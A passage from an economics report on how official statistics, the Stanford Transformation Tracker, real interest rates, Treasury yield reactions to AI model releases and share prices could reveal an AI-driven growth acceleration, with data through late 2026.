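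BLS uses BEA's output figures to calculate labour productivity, which it publishes about five weeks after the quarter ends and revises about a month later. The third quarter of 2026 shows how the releases interleave:

| Date | Release | Growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2026 | GDP, first estimate | 3.4% |
| 5 November 2026 | Productivity, first estimate | 3.6% |
| 25 November 2026 | GDP, second estimate | 4.3% |
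| 8 December 2026 | Productivity, revised | Not yet published |
| 23 December 2026 | GDP, third estimate | Not yet published |
| September 2027 | Yearly GDP update | Not yet published |

Politics can delay the release of economic data. According to The Productivity Institute, a 43-day government shutdown delayed the productivity figures for the third quarter of 2025 by two months, to 8 January 2026.

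### How much the estimates change

From 2000 to 2024, BEA's estimate of a quarter's growth rate changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, ignoring direction, between the first estimate and the third. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, found a larger average gap, 1.21 points, between the first and latest estimates of real growth for 1999–2022. Upward and downward revisions cancelled out, so the first estimates were not systematically too high or too low.

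The standard deviation of those revisions was 1.56 points. If revisions follow a normal distribution, 90% of them fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, or about 2.6 points either way. So the first estimate of 3.4% for the third quarter of 2026 was compatible with an eventual figure between about 0.8% and 6.0%. For the second estimate of 4.3%, the same method gives a range of roughly 1.8% to 6.7%.

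Those ranges may be a little wide, since BEA reports that early revisions have shrunk by more than half since 2010–2014. But revisions in 2026 have been large. BEA put second-quarter growth at 1.5% in its first two estimates and 2.2% in its third, according to Financial Express (2026), and the third-quarter revision was larger.

To detect an acceleration, statisticians need to know whether growth is unusually fast, and early GDP estimates are less reliable on this than on whether the economy is growing at all. BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) reports that they give the right direction 95% of the time, but correctly place growth above, near or below its trend only about 78% of the time.

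The parts of GDP that include the AI building boom are revised most. In Fixler and colleagues' data, the average revision to real growth was 1.1 percentage points for consumer spending, 4.7 points for equipment and intellectual property, and 8.3 points for business structures, which include data centres. First estimates of growth in structures were about 3 points too low on average. For equipment and intellectual property, the average revision was 3.2 points in current prices, so changes to price indexes probably account for much of the difference.

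Productivity estimates change when estimates of output or hours worked are revised. Quartz (2026) reported in June that BLS had cut its estimate of productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%, and in August BLS raised it back to 0.8%. Earlier in the year, BLS (2026) had lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. Its output estimates did not change, so average productivity growth since the end of 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That 0.2-point revision is nearly three times the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu expects AI to add to total factor productivity.

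### How many quarters it takes

Suppose quarterly growth rates, expressed as annual rates, scatter around their long-run average with a standard deviation of s points. The average of n quarters scatters less, by s/√n, because good and bad quarters offset each other. If nothing has changed, that average will exceed the long-run average by more than 1.645 × s/√n only 5% of the time. Setting this margin equal to the true rise in growth, Δ (delta), and solving for n gives:

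n ≈ (1.645 × s/Δ)²

Halving the size of a rise in growth roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it. With s at 2.5 points, a rise of one point takes about 17 quarters to detect, a rise of two points about five, and a rise of eight points one.

The table replaces the illustrative 2.5 with figures from the data. The productivity figure uses the ten quarters from the start of 2024 to mid-2026 in BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), when productivity growth ranged from −0.9% to 5.2%. The real GDP figure comes from Fixler and Grimm's *Reliability of the NIPA Estimates of U.S. Economic Activity* (2005), and the current-price GDP figure comes from Fixler and colleagues.

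| Series | s | Rise of 1 point | Rise of 2 points | Rise of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2.5 | 17 quarters | 5 | 1 |
| Productivity, 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.0 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Real GDP, 1983–2002 | 2.4 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| GDP in current prices, 1999–2022 | 5.9 | 95 | 24 | 2 |

The last row is so high mainly because it includes the pandemic's collapse and rebound. Another shock of that size before 2030 could hide even a substantial AI boom for years. The productivity row probably understates the wait, because it is based on only ten calm quarters. The 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 1.35 to 3.6, so detecting a one-point rise could take anywhere from five to 35 quarters.

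#### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives only an even chance of detection. After n quarters the expected average sits exactly on the threshold, so half the time it will fall short. An 80% chance takes about 2.3 times as many quarters. If growth stepped up on 1 January 2028 and GDP growth scattered as it did in 1983–2002, the evidence would arrive on these dates:

| Extra growth per year | Even chance of detection | 80% chance of detection |
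|---|---|---|
| 8 points | April 2028 | April 2028 |
| 2 points | January 2029 | April 2030 |
| 1 point | January 2032 | January 2037 |

Several other simplifications make the wait look too short. The formula treats the old average as known, but economists have to estimate it. If they estimate it from the 48 quarters between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, detecting a one-point rise in productivity growth takes 14 quarters instead of 11. The formula also treats each quarter's growth as independent, but booms and recessions last several quarters. If each quarter's growth had a correlation of 0.3 with the previous one's, the wait to detect a one-point rise in GDP growth would lengthen from 16 quarters to about 30. Data revisions add noise as well. If they were pure error, unrelated to true growth, they would lengthen the 16-quarter wait to 23.

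The test also gives false alarms, about one every five years if it is applied to each new quarter separately. Choosing the starting date after looking at the data makes them much more common, because almost any series contains a run of good quarters.

A sudden step is unrealistic as well, since firms adopt AI gradually. Suppose extra growth started at half a point and rose by another half-point every quarter. With s at 2.4, the average since the start would cross the threshold after six quarters, when growth would be three points above its old rate.

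Under the weak-links formula, making a third of paid work free over three years would add about 7.7 points a year to growth if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 2.6 points if it is 0.25. Economists would have an even chance of detecting the larger increase after one quarter of GDP data and the smaller one after three quarters. If the smaller gain were spread over ten years, it would add less than 0.8 points a year, and economists would need more than six years of data for an even chance of detecting it. Broad automation before 2030 would therefore be much easier to recognise than the slow spread of AI that most economists expect.

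### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Growth rates are not the only place to look. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity", a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth speed up rapidly. At the time he concluded that it was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which explains the lab's Transformation Tracker, keeps three of his tests and drops the others:

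| Nordhaus's test | Kept? | Reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth is rising | Yes | |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes | |
| Capital can easily replace labour | No | Timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
| Capital is growing faster than output | No | The ratio could rise at first and fall later |
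| Productivity growth outside the official accounts is rising | No | No regularly updated estimates exist |

The fifth test is ambiguous because the ratio of capital to output may rise at first, if companies build data centres long before these raise output much. The ratio would fall once machines do most of the work, because each unit of capital would then produce more. The lab plans to restore the sixth test using its own research on benefits that GDP leaves out.

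The lab adds output growth, real interest rates and two energy measures. It also tracks how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital, including those at every supplier. If that share reached 100% for electronics, machines would be making machines with no paid human work at any stage, which is the condition for growth in the models where growth is most explosive.

For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates many paths after 2019 in which the indicator stays around its 2010 level, and checks where the actual one-year average falls among them. An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence. Anything else is neutral. For GDP growth with s at 2.4, the simple formula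 gives a mild threshold about one point above normal over a year and a strong threshold about two points above, but the lab's simulations also allow for persistence and for uncertainty about the trend.

These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
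| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity; total energy use; both measures of capital's share along the supply chain |
| Contradictory | None |

Six of the twelve indicators stood at or above the 80th percentile, when chance alone would put two or three there. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests. The simulations hold each indicator level from 2010, so one that was already rising before 2019 can get a strong reading just by continuing to rise. The lab chose this deliberately because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. But its notes describe both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, and those trends began well before generative AI. Several of the others overlap because they all measure spending on computers and software.

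The neutral readings for output and productivity are more informative, and later data seem unlikely to have changed the labour productivity reading. When the lab published its July readings, the latest figures showed productivity 2.9% higher than a year earlier. By the third quarter, annual growth had slowed to 2.1%.

### Productivity and the labour share in late 2026

US labour productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune (2026). Output rose by 3.7% and hours worked by 0.1%. Economists had expected productivity growth of 2.8%, Mutikani reported for Reuters in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*.

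BLS (2026) has scheduled its first revision of these figures for 8 December, so 3.6% was still the latest estimate of third-quarter productivity growth at the start of the month. That figure will probably rise, because BLS used BEA's first estimate of output, and BEA has since revised GDP growth up by 0.9 points, partly because of new software prices. When BEA raised second-quarter GDP growth by 0.7 points, BLS raised productivity growth by the same amount, from 1.4% to 2.1%. A similar change now would put third-quarter productivity growth at about 4.5%.

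Even 4.5% growth in a single quarter would not pass the test. Growth has averaged 2.1% since 1947, and with s at 2.0, a quarter has to exceed that average by about 3.3 points, to about 5.4%. The third quarter of 2025 came close at 5.2%, but growth fell to 1.6% and 0.8% in the next two quarters.

Growth averaged over longer periods comes closer to the threshold for a detectable change. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. With 27 quarters in the recent period and 48 in the earlier one, the gap would have to be about 0.8 points to count as a change, and it is 0.7. The scatter was also larger than 2.0 during the pandemic, which raises the threshold further. Recent growth looks normal compared with the whole period since 1947.

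The labour share for the same businesses was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most growth models use a different measure, labour's share of all income, which is about 60%. In August BLS put the second-quarter share at 52.9%, but it must have revised that figure upwards since then, because 53.0% is now the record low. The first-quarter share was revised down, from the 54.1% that Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported to 53.7%. Revisions of this size are about half as large as the quarterly changes people are trying to explain.

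### AI or something else?

Productivity growth picked up at the beginning of 2023 and averaged 2.7% a year until the third quarter of 2025, according to Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. ChatGPT had appeared only weeks before the pick-up, and few firms could have reorganised around it by then. Productivity growth has also slowed while AI has spread, from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.1% in both 2025 and the year to the third quarter of 2026. AI could still be making a small contribution that other changes have offset, but it seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the earlier pick-up.

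Hiring is a better explanation for the growth in output per hour in 2023 and 2024. Indeed Hiring Lab points out that firms hired rapidly in 2022, which pushed down output per hour, and describes the growth since then as a reversal of that slump. Such a rebound ends once the new staff are fully occupied.

Slow hiring has kept productivity up since. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output grew by 2.5% and hours by 0.2%. ColoradoBiz reported in January that economists credited AI investment with raising output while hiring slowed. That claim is about building data centres, which can raise output per hour even if nobody uses them. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, employers would probably be laying people off and advertising fewer jobs. In September 2026, job openings rose by 333,000 to 7.52 million, more people quit, and layoffs stayed at about 1.6 million.

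The business cycle explains most of the variation in productivity growth from one quarter to the next. When demand picks up, firms usually get more out of their existing staff before hiring more. In the ten quarters to mid-2026 that BLS lists, hours never grew faster than an annual rate of 1.0%, while output growth ranged from −0.9% to 5.4%. Productivity growth therefore rose and fell almost exactly with output growth.

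Prices contributed more than productivity to the latest large fall in the labour share, which equals labour costs per unit of output divided by the price of that output. BLS's August figures show that in the second quarter hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7%, productivity at 1.4% and output prices at 7.0%. If productivity had not grown, the labour share would still have dropped from 53.7% to about 53.2%, roughly two-thirds of the recorded fall. Mutikani attributes rising price pressures in 2026 to the war with Iran, and such pressures provide no evidence about automation. The share has also been falling for decades, which GDN Online attributes to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation.

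AI's effect on both figures was therefore probably small as of late 2026. Consistent with this, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity, and the industries most exposed to AI had not widened their lead. A wider lead that lasted through a period of normal hiring would be much stronger evidence of an AI effect than another good quarter for the whole economy.

### Which signals would move first

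Some signals would move before AI did much work, and others only after it had changed output:

| Signal | How soon the figures appear | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rates and share prices | Immediately | Inflation policy, government borrowing, investors' mood |
| Spending on chips and data centres | A month after the quarter | Overbuilding |
| Share of firms using AI | Every two weeks | Light use that changes little |
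| Jobs and hours | About a week after the month | Recession, lower immigration |
| Labour productivity | Five weeks after the quarter | Changes in demand, slow hiring |
| Labour share | Five weeks after the quarter | Changes in output prices |

Financial markets would probably react first, because investors trade on the growth they expect. Capital spending comes next. It has already surged, but it would have done so whether or not the companies turn out to be right about AI. Electricity generation, which the Stanford lab rated as mild evidence, would also rise in either case.

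The first signal specific to automation would probably be a large rise in the share of work tasks AI does, followed by falling hours in the occupations most exposed to it. A sudden fall in employment could show up in BLS data within weeks, since the jobs figures for November 2026 came out on 4 December. But companies have tended to make automation layoffs during downturns, so the fall could at first look like an ordinary recession. If displaced workers quickly found other work, total hours might not fall at all.

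Labour productivity avoids that last problem. In the invented country, AI took over 12% of working hours, and output per hour rose by about 14% whether or not people filled the freed hours with new work. Over three years, that is about 4.5 points a year. With s at 2.0, the chance of detecting it would be better than even after one quarter and 80% after two. Productivity would therefore probably be the first official statistic to give convincing evidence of broad automation, though several others would have moved before it.

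In the same example, the labour share fell by about eight points even when people filled the freed hours. Spread over three years, that is about two-thirds of a point per quarter, slightly less than the fall BLS first reported for the second quarter of 2026, which was mostly due to a surge in prices. Several such falls in a row without a price surge would be hard to explain by anything other than broad automation.

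The most thorough check, BEA's comprehensive update, would come much later. The last one was in 2023, so the next is due in about 2028. If broad automation arrived in 2029, the first comprehensive update to cover it would come around 2033.

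## What do interest rates say about expected growth?

If investors expected AI to make people much richer, interest rates would probably rise before output did. Share prices are a less direct guide, because a company's shares can rise when investors expect it to take business from its rivals. Government bonds don't have that problem, since the US government owes bondholders the same amount whichever AI company succeeds.

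A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding the bond until the government repays it. When investors sell bonds, bond prices fall and yields rise. Most US government bonds, called Treasuries, pay a fixed number of dollars, so their yields include compensation for expected inflation. Since 1997 the government has also sold inflation-linked bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. TIPS yields are the most direct, though imperfect, measure of real interest rates.

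### Why people who expect to be richer save less

In the January 2023 post *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that investors who expected AI to transform the economy would push real interest rates far above their usual level. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what is publicly known.

Suppose someone can spend $100 today or lend it for a year. The money will be worth less to them next year for two reasons. People are impatient, and they value an extra dollar less when they are richer. The number θ (theta) measures how quickly that value falls. If consumption rises by 1%, an extra dollar loses about θ% of its value, so when θ is 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. People will lend only if the interest makes up for both losses:

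real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth of consumption

If the rate were lower than this, people would try to borrow against their higher future income and few would want to lend, so the rate would have to rise until enough people were willing to postpone spending. With impatience of 1% a year and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. In the data that Chow and colleagues used, real rates had never gone above 5%.

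Expecting extinction raises interest rates, as impatience does, because people gain nothing from savings they won't live to spend. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds one percentage point to the rate. Expecting a disaster that would leave people alive but poorer lowers the rate, because an extra dollar would be worth more to them afterward.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the argument, gives a range for a related parameter that implies a θ between 0.5 and 5. One extra point of growth would therefore add between half a point and five points to the real rate.

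### Why a chance of great wealth has a small effect

Investors are uncertain about AI, which weakens the argument considerably. Suppose there is a 20% chance that consumption will be five times as high in ten years, and an 80% chance that it will grow by the usual 2% a year. With ordinary growth, people will be 1.22 times as rich in ten years, so with θ at 1 an extra dollar then is worth 82% as much as a dollar today. If consumption rises fivefold, it is worth only 20% as much. The average is 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 20, or about 70 cents, and ten years of impatience reduces that to 63 cents.

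An inflation-linked bond that pays $1 in ten years would therefore cost 63 cents today, a yield of about 4.6% a year with continuous compounding. The rich future has a 20% probability but accounts for only 4 of the 69.5 cents. The table shows the same calculation for other beliefs.

| What people expect in ten years | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth a year, for certain | 3.0% |
| 10% chance of fivefold consumption | 3.8% |
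| 20% chance of fivefold consumption | 4.6% |
| 20% chance of unlimited consumption | 5.2% |
| 20% chance of extinction | 5.2% |
| 20% chance of being a fifth poorer than today | 2.0% |
| 20% chance of fivefold consumption and 20% chance of being a fifth poorer | 3.5% |
| Fivefold consumption, for certain | 17.1% |

Unlimited wealth and extinction give the same interest rate because an extra dollar is worthless in both. In the second-to-last row, average consumption nearly doubles in ten years, but the rate is only half a percentage point higher than with ordinary growth. An investor who thinks AI could either enrich or impoverish people would therefore pay almost the same price for a safe bond as one who expects ordinary growth.

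Broad automation before 2030 could have an even smaller effect on the ten-year rate, because that rate depends on how rich people expect to be in ten years, not on when the growth happens. Under the weak-links formula, making a third of paid work free would raise consumption by 25% or 8%. If everyone were sure of that gain, the ten-year real rate would rise by 2.2 or 0.8 points respectively. If investors gave it a 14% chance, the probability economists gave the survey's rapid scenario, the rate would rise by only 0.3 or 0.1 points.

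The real yield on a three-year bond would rise more, because the same gain would arrive over three years instead of ten. A 14% chance of a 25% gain would raise it by about 0.9 percentage points. But yields on short bonds mostly depend on where investors expect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set its interest rate, so a rise of that size would be hard to attribute to AI.

### Whether rates follow growth in practice

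Chow and colleagues compared real yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and found that higher yields came before faster growth. In the academic paper, they also used forecasts from 89 countries and found that real rates rise when forecasters expect faster growth.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that they have less evidence than it appears, because inflation-linked bonds are recent and the ten-year periods overlap heavily. Several earlier studies found a weak or even negative link between interest rates and growth, which Chow and colleagues attribute to poor estimates of expected inflation and a mixing of time horizons. Over a year or two, high rates go with low growth because a central bank slows the economy when it raises rates, but over decades fast growth should cause high rates.

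At the end of 2022, the 30-year real yield was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably more than 30 years away or investors were badly wrong. This is a convincing argument against confident forecasts of explosive growth within a decade, but a much weaker one against a one-in-ten chance of it. In the table, that chance adds less than a percentage point to real rates, and other forces, such as an ageing population, can move them by that much.

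Prices also reflect a forecast only if people with enough money to move them have thought about the question, and in 2022 probably few bond traders were studying AI. Anyone who bet then that real rates would rise has since made money, though rates may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI.

The academic paper describes some cases in which fast growth would not raise interest rates. If people cared only about having more than their neighbours, growth that enriched everyone equally would leave an extra dollar as valuable as before. New products could have the same effect, because people would keep finding things worth buying. Rates would also not rise if nobody foresaw the growth.

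### Bond yields when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked directly for a reaction to AI news. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took transformative AI seriously and the standard argument were right, good news about AI should have raised long-term yields.

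Treasury yields fell rather than rose around the average AI model release. They dropped by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Inflation-linked yields fell too. The falls usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model.

Andrews and Farboodi then judged whether each release was good or bad news using Metaculus, a site where people forecast when the first general AI system will appear. Forecasts moved earlier around seventeen releases and later around thirteen. To see how often such changes in yields would occur by chance, they repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. The table gives the probability of a change at least as large occurring by chance, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

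| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 0.7% | 4% |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 98% | 74% |

The fall around good news is therefore unlikely to be luck, although a stricter test raises the 4% in the middle row to 12%. The result does not depend on any single release, and its direction is the same in each of the three years. It is less certain that yields stay lower for six weeks. A fall of 0.1 percentage points at each of 30 releases would add up to three points, but Treasury yields were no lower at the end of 2025 than when ChatGPT appeared, so other news must have offset the falls or they must have reversed.

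In the standard model, the falls in interest rates would mean that investors became more pessimistic about growth or thought extreme outcomes (extinction or unlimited abundance) less likely. With θ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the equation multiplies expected growth by θ. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would total 1.47 points, most of the usual 2% annual growth in income per person. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid progress in AI persuaded investors that growth would nearly stop.

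Extreme outcomes cannot be the whole explanation either. Extinction or unlimited abundance would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in the probability of these outcomes should not affect the bonds' relative price. But around the releases, long-term ordinary Treasuries became slightly more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones. This suggests investors also expected lower long-run inflation, though the statistical evidence is only marginal.

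Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the paper based on releases in 2023–24, answered its title question "No". Andrews and Farboodi now lean toward yes. They argue that model releases would not move bonds that have no direct connection with AI unless investors took AI's wider effects seriously. Their evidence supports that more cautious conclusion, but it can't show which effects investors have in mind.

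### Why good news about AI might lower rates

A single rate for the whole economy hides differences between people. Suppose owners of capital and workers each account for half of consumption, and over ten years AI makes the owners five times as rich and the workers a fifth poorer. Total consumption grows by about 11% a year, but the workers want to save for harder times. With impatience of 1% and θ at 1, they would lend at a real rate of −1.2%.

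The result depends on whether the owners can borrow. At −1.2% they would want to borrow heavily against their future wealth, which would push the rate back up. Chow and colleagues think this would happen, because the people with the most wealth have the most influence on prices. But if lenders won't accept uncertain AI profits as collateral, or the owners are too unsure of their gains to take on debt, the workers' wish to save sets the rate.

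Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a detailed model of such an economy. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at all maturities, even when firms adopt AI very quickly, so a calm bond market would be weak evidence about expected growth.

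An earlier model by the same economist, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), gives the opposite result. In it, each household's share of AI's future earnings depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. As Blockworks explains, people rush to invest before AI labour becomes the main source of income. Lenders give up some of that chance to build wealth, so they ask for a high rate, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% instead of about 3%. In both models AI's gains go to owners, but the models differ on whether people can improve their position by saving now, which nobody can yet observe.

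A simpler possibility is that the wealthy save a larger share of their income. If AI's gains go mostly to them, demand for safe assets will rise and yields will fall. Andrews and Farboodi note that this would allow good news about AI to lower yields even if everyone expected to be richer.

#### Treasuries as a bet on AI

Faster growth also makes it easier for the US government to pay its debts. Lustig, Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* starts from Congressional Budget Office estimates. If annual productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, tax revenue falls by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare, falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth improves the budget by a similar amount.

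By their calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth makes the existing debt worth $1.3 trillion more, or about 4% of its market value. If investors fully priced this in, Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 points. They report an average fall of 0.09 points over fifteen days around 17 model releases. At that rate, investors would need to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.01 points to produce it. In Andrews and Farboodi's standard model, a fall of similar size implies lower expected growth, so the same movement in yields can mean optimism or pessimism about AI.

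The calculation rests on strong assumptions. The government is likely to run deficits for the next 30 years, so Lustig and colleagues have to attribute the whole value of its debt to surpluses after 2055. They also warn that Congress could give the extra revenue away, as it did when tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. Broad automation adds another problem because it would move income from wages, the source of most government revenue, to profits.

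Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of the fiscal effect in the price of insurance against a US default, which barely moved around most releases. This is only mild evidence against the theory, since investors might worry less about inflation or future deficits without changing their view of outright default.

### The rise in yields in 2026

Treasury yields rose in 2026, which could be read as a sign of higher expected growth. The ten-year yield was below 4% in late February, when the United States went to war with Iran, and peaked at 5.36% on 7 October, its highest since 2002 (Bloomberg, *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle*, 2026). It had been 4.75% at the end of July (MundoNow, *Markets Sound Alarm*, 2026). After the peak, it dropped towards 4.8% in early November and was back at 5.06% on 3 December (More, *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*, 2026).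 The next day it fell to about 5.02% after an unexpected loss of 6,000 jobs in November (*US-Staatsanleihen*, 2026, in German).

Much of the rise was in real yields. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) put the 30-year real yield at around 3% in August, close to an 18-year high, while inflation expectations stayed broadly steady. The government sold ordinary 30-year bonds that week at a yield of 5.22%, so investors were allowing for average inflation of a little over 2%. In *Is It Real?* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn also found that most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and late September was real.

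With impatience of 1% and θ at 1, a 30-year real yield of 3% is what the equation gives for ordinary growth of 2%, far below explosive growth. If the whole 1.4-point rise in the yield since the end of 2022 reflected higher expected growth, investors would now expect consumption in 30 years to be about 50% higher than they expected before. The rise has several other possible causes, and each would leave different evidence.

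| Possible cause | What would probably happen | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| War, oil and inflation | Ordinary yields rise much more than inflation-linked ones | Most of the rise to September was in real yields |
| Higher Federal Reserve rates | Short-term real yields rise most | Traders expected several increases, but 30-year real yields also rose |
| Government deficits | Yields jump after bad budget news, and Treasuries lose ground to other safe assets | The deficit was large but steady, at about 6% of GDP |
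| AI borrowing | Yields rise as companies sell more bonds and fall when building plans are in doubt | Yields fell sharply during two AI scares in October |
| Higher expected growth | Long-term real yields rise and stay high, and fall when investors doubt AI | Yields fell sharply during two AI scares in October |

Inflation clearly moved yields from day to day. On 14 October, within moments of a high inflation report, the ten-year yield jumped from 5.19% to 5.33% (Richter 2026, *Long-Term Treasury Yields Buffeted by Hot Inflation and Cracks in AI Mania*). Inflation affects real yields less directly, because investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight it by raising its own rate, as it did in September, to 3.75–4%. But a temporary increase does little to a 30-year yield. If short-term rates were one point higher for three years, their 30-year average would rise by only 0.1 points. Uncertainty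 about what the Federal Reserve will do can add more, because investors demand extra return for the risk.

Deficits are better at explaining high yields than sudden rises in yields. Fortune (2026) reports that the US deficit was on course to reach $2 trillion in fiscal year 2026, with government debt at $40 trillion. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors now pay less for the safety of Treasuries and sell them when budget news is bad. A large, long-lasting deficit can raise yields suddenly if investors lose patience with it. But British and German ten-year real yields were also around their highest in more than a decade, so a purely American cause cannot fully explain the high yields.

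AI borrowing is new and adds to government borrowing. The Dallas Fed (2026) estimated in February that it could add long-term debt equal to about an eighth of what the Treasury was adding in 2026. Investors and analysts told Reuters that the combination was a leading reason for higher real yields. AI borrowing alone is too small to explain the whole rise, but yields depend on the return lenders require to buy the next bond, and governments were not borrowing less to offset the new debt.

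The October scares show why the effects of borrowing and growth expectations on yields are hard to separate. In the 24 hours after the inflation report, the yield fell by 0.29 points to 5.04% as investors sold the shares and bonds of AI companies. On 22 October it fell by 0.19 points to 4.95% on worries about debt-funded AI building, according to RTTNews' *Ten-Year Yield Plunges Below 5% For First Time In A Month* (2026). Lower growth expectations would reduce yields, but so would a smaller building programme or a rush to safety. A rush to safety would also have followed a scare unrelated to AI.

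Both falls in yields are some evidence against the theory that Treasuries are a bet on AI, because under that theory bad news about AI should have raised yields. Two days of panic selling can't refute the theory, but they suggest that the effect it describes is smaller than the effects that push yields down on such news.

Economists disagree about whether AI will permanently raise interest rates. The debate is usually about the neutral rate, the real rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps. Economists have to estimate this rate because they can't observe it. In a February 2026 poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, nearly 60% of economists said AI's effect on the neutral rate would probably be negligible, according to Robeco's *Divergent* (2026). Federal Reserve policymakers have also been debating the question (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026).

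Dolan reported in May, in *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world*, that the Institute of International Finance and Barclays expect AI to raise the neutral rate through heavy investment and higher productivity. The asset manager PIMCO thinks the neutral rate may fall in the medium term, because people will save more as a precaution and the government's finances will look better, even if AI raises growth later. Dario Perkins of TS Lombard, whom Dolan cites, points out that estimates of the neutral rate have moved closely with workers' share of income. He argues that either that share must recover or talk of permanently higher yields is probably wrong. The labour share has since reached a record low, and in Maresca's 2026 model the safe rate falls because income shifts away from workers.

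Growth expectations probably explain only a small part of the 2026 rise in the ten-year Treasury yield, which gained about one percentage point in nine months. If growth expectations explained all of it, bond investors would have raised their growth forecast for the next decade by more than the 0.7 points that the median economist thinks rapid AI progress would add compared with moderate progress. In October, Barclays still thought the sell-off did not yet reflect sustained productivity growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *US 10-Year Treasury Yield Soars To 24-Year High*.

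A slowdown in AI building would help separate the causes of high real yields. If technology companies cut their borrowing while inflation was falling, and long-term real yields still stayed near 3%, faster expected growth would become a much more plausible explanation. If yields fell along with borrowing, lenders had probably been responding to the supply of bonds.

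## Why do share prices move on a different timetable?

A share price depends on the profits investors expect a company to earn over decades, so it can fall by a tenth in a day without any change in economic output. Share prices are also a poor guide to expected growth, because a richer economy doesn't always mean higher profits for the companies whose shares people can buy.

### What a share price measures

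A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future payouts, such as dividends. A payout is worth less to investors the longer they have to wait for it and the riskier it is, so they discount it at the return they require. If payouts grow at a steady rate, then:

price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth of payouts)

Suppose a company will pay $5 a share next year and its payouts grow by 2% a year, as fast as the economy. Investors require a 7% return, which is a real interest rate of 3% plus 4 percentage points for risk. The share is worth 5 ÷ (0.07 − 0.02), or $100.

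Now suppose AI permanently raises the economy's growth rate to 4%. With θ at 1, the standard interest-rate equation implies that real rates also rise by two points. The price then depends on how the company itself fares:

| What happens | Next year's payout | Growth of payouts | Required return | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | $5 | 2% | 7% | $100 |
| Payouts keep up with the faster economy | $5 | 4% | 9% | $100 |
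| The same, but interest rates rise twice as much | $5 | 4% | 11% | $71 |
| Competition keeps payouts growing at the old rate | $5 | 2% | 9% | $71 |
| New companies take a fifth of the business | $4 | 4% | 9% | $80 |
| The company takes business from rivals | $7.50 | 4% | 9% | $150 |

The economy grows by 4% in every row but the first, yet the price ranges from $71 to $150.

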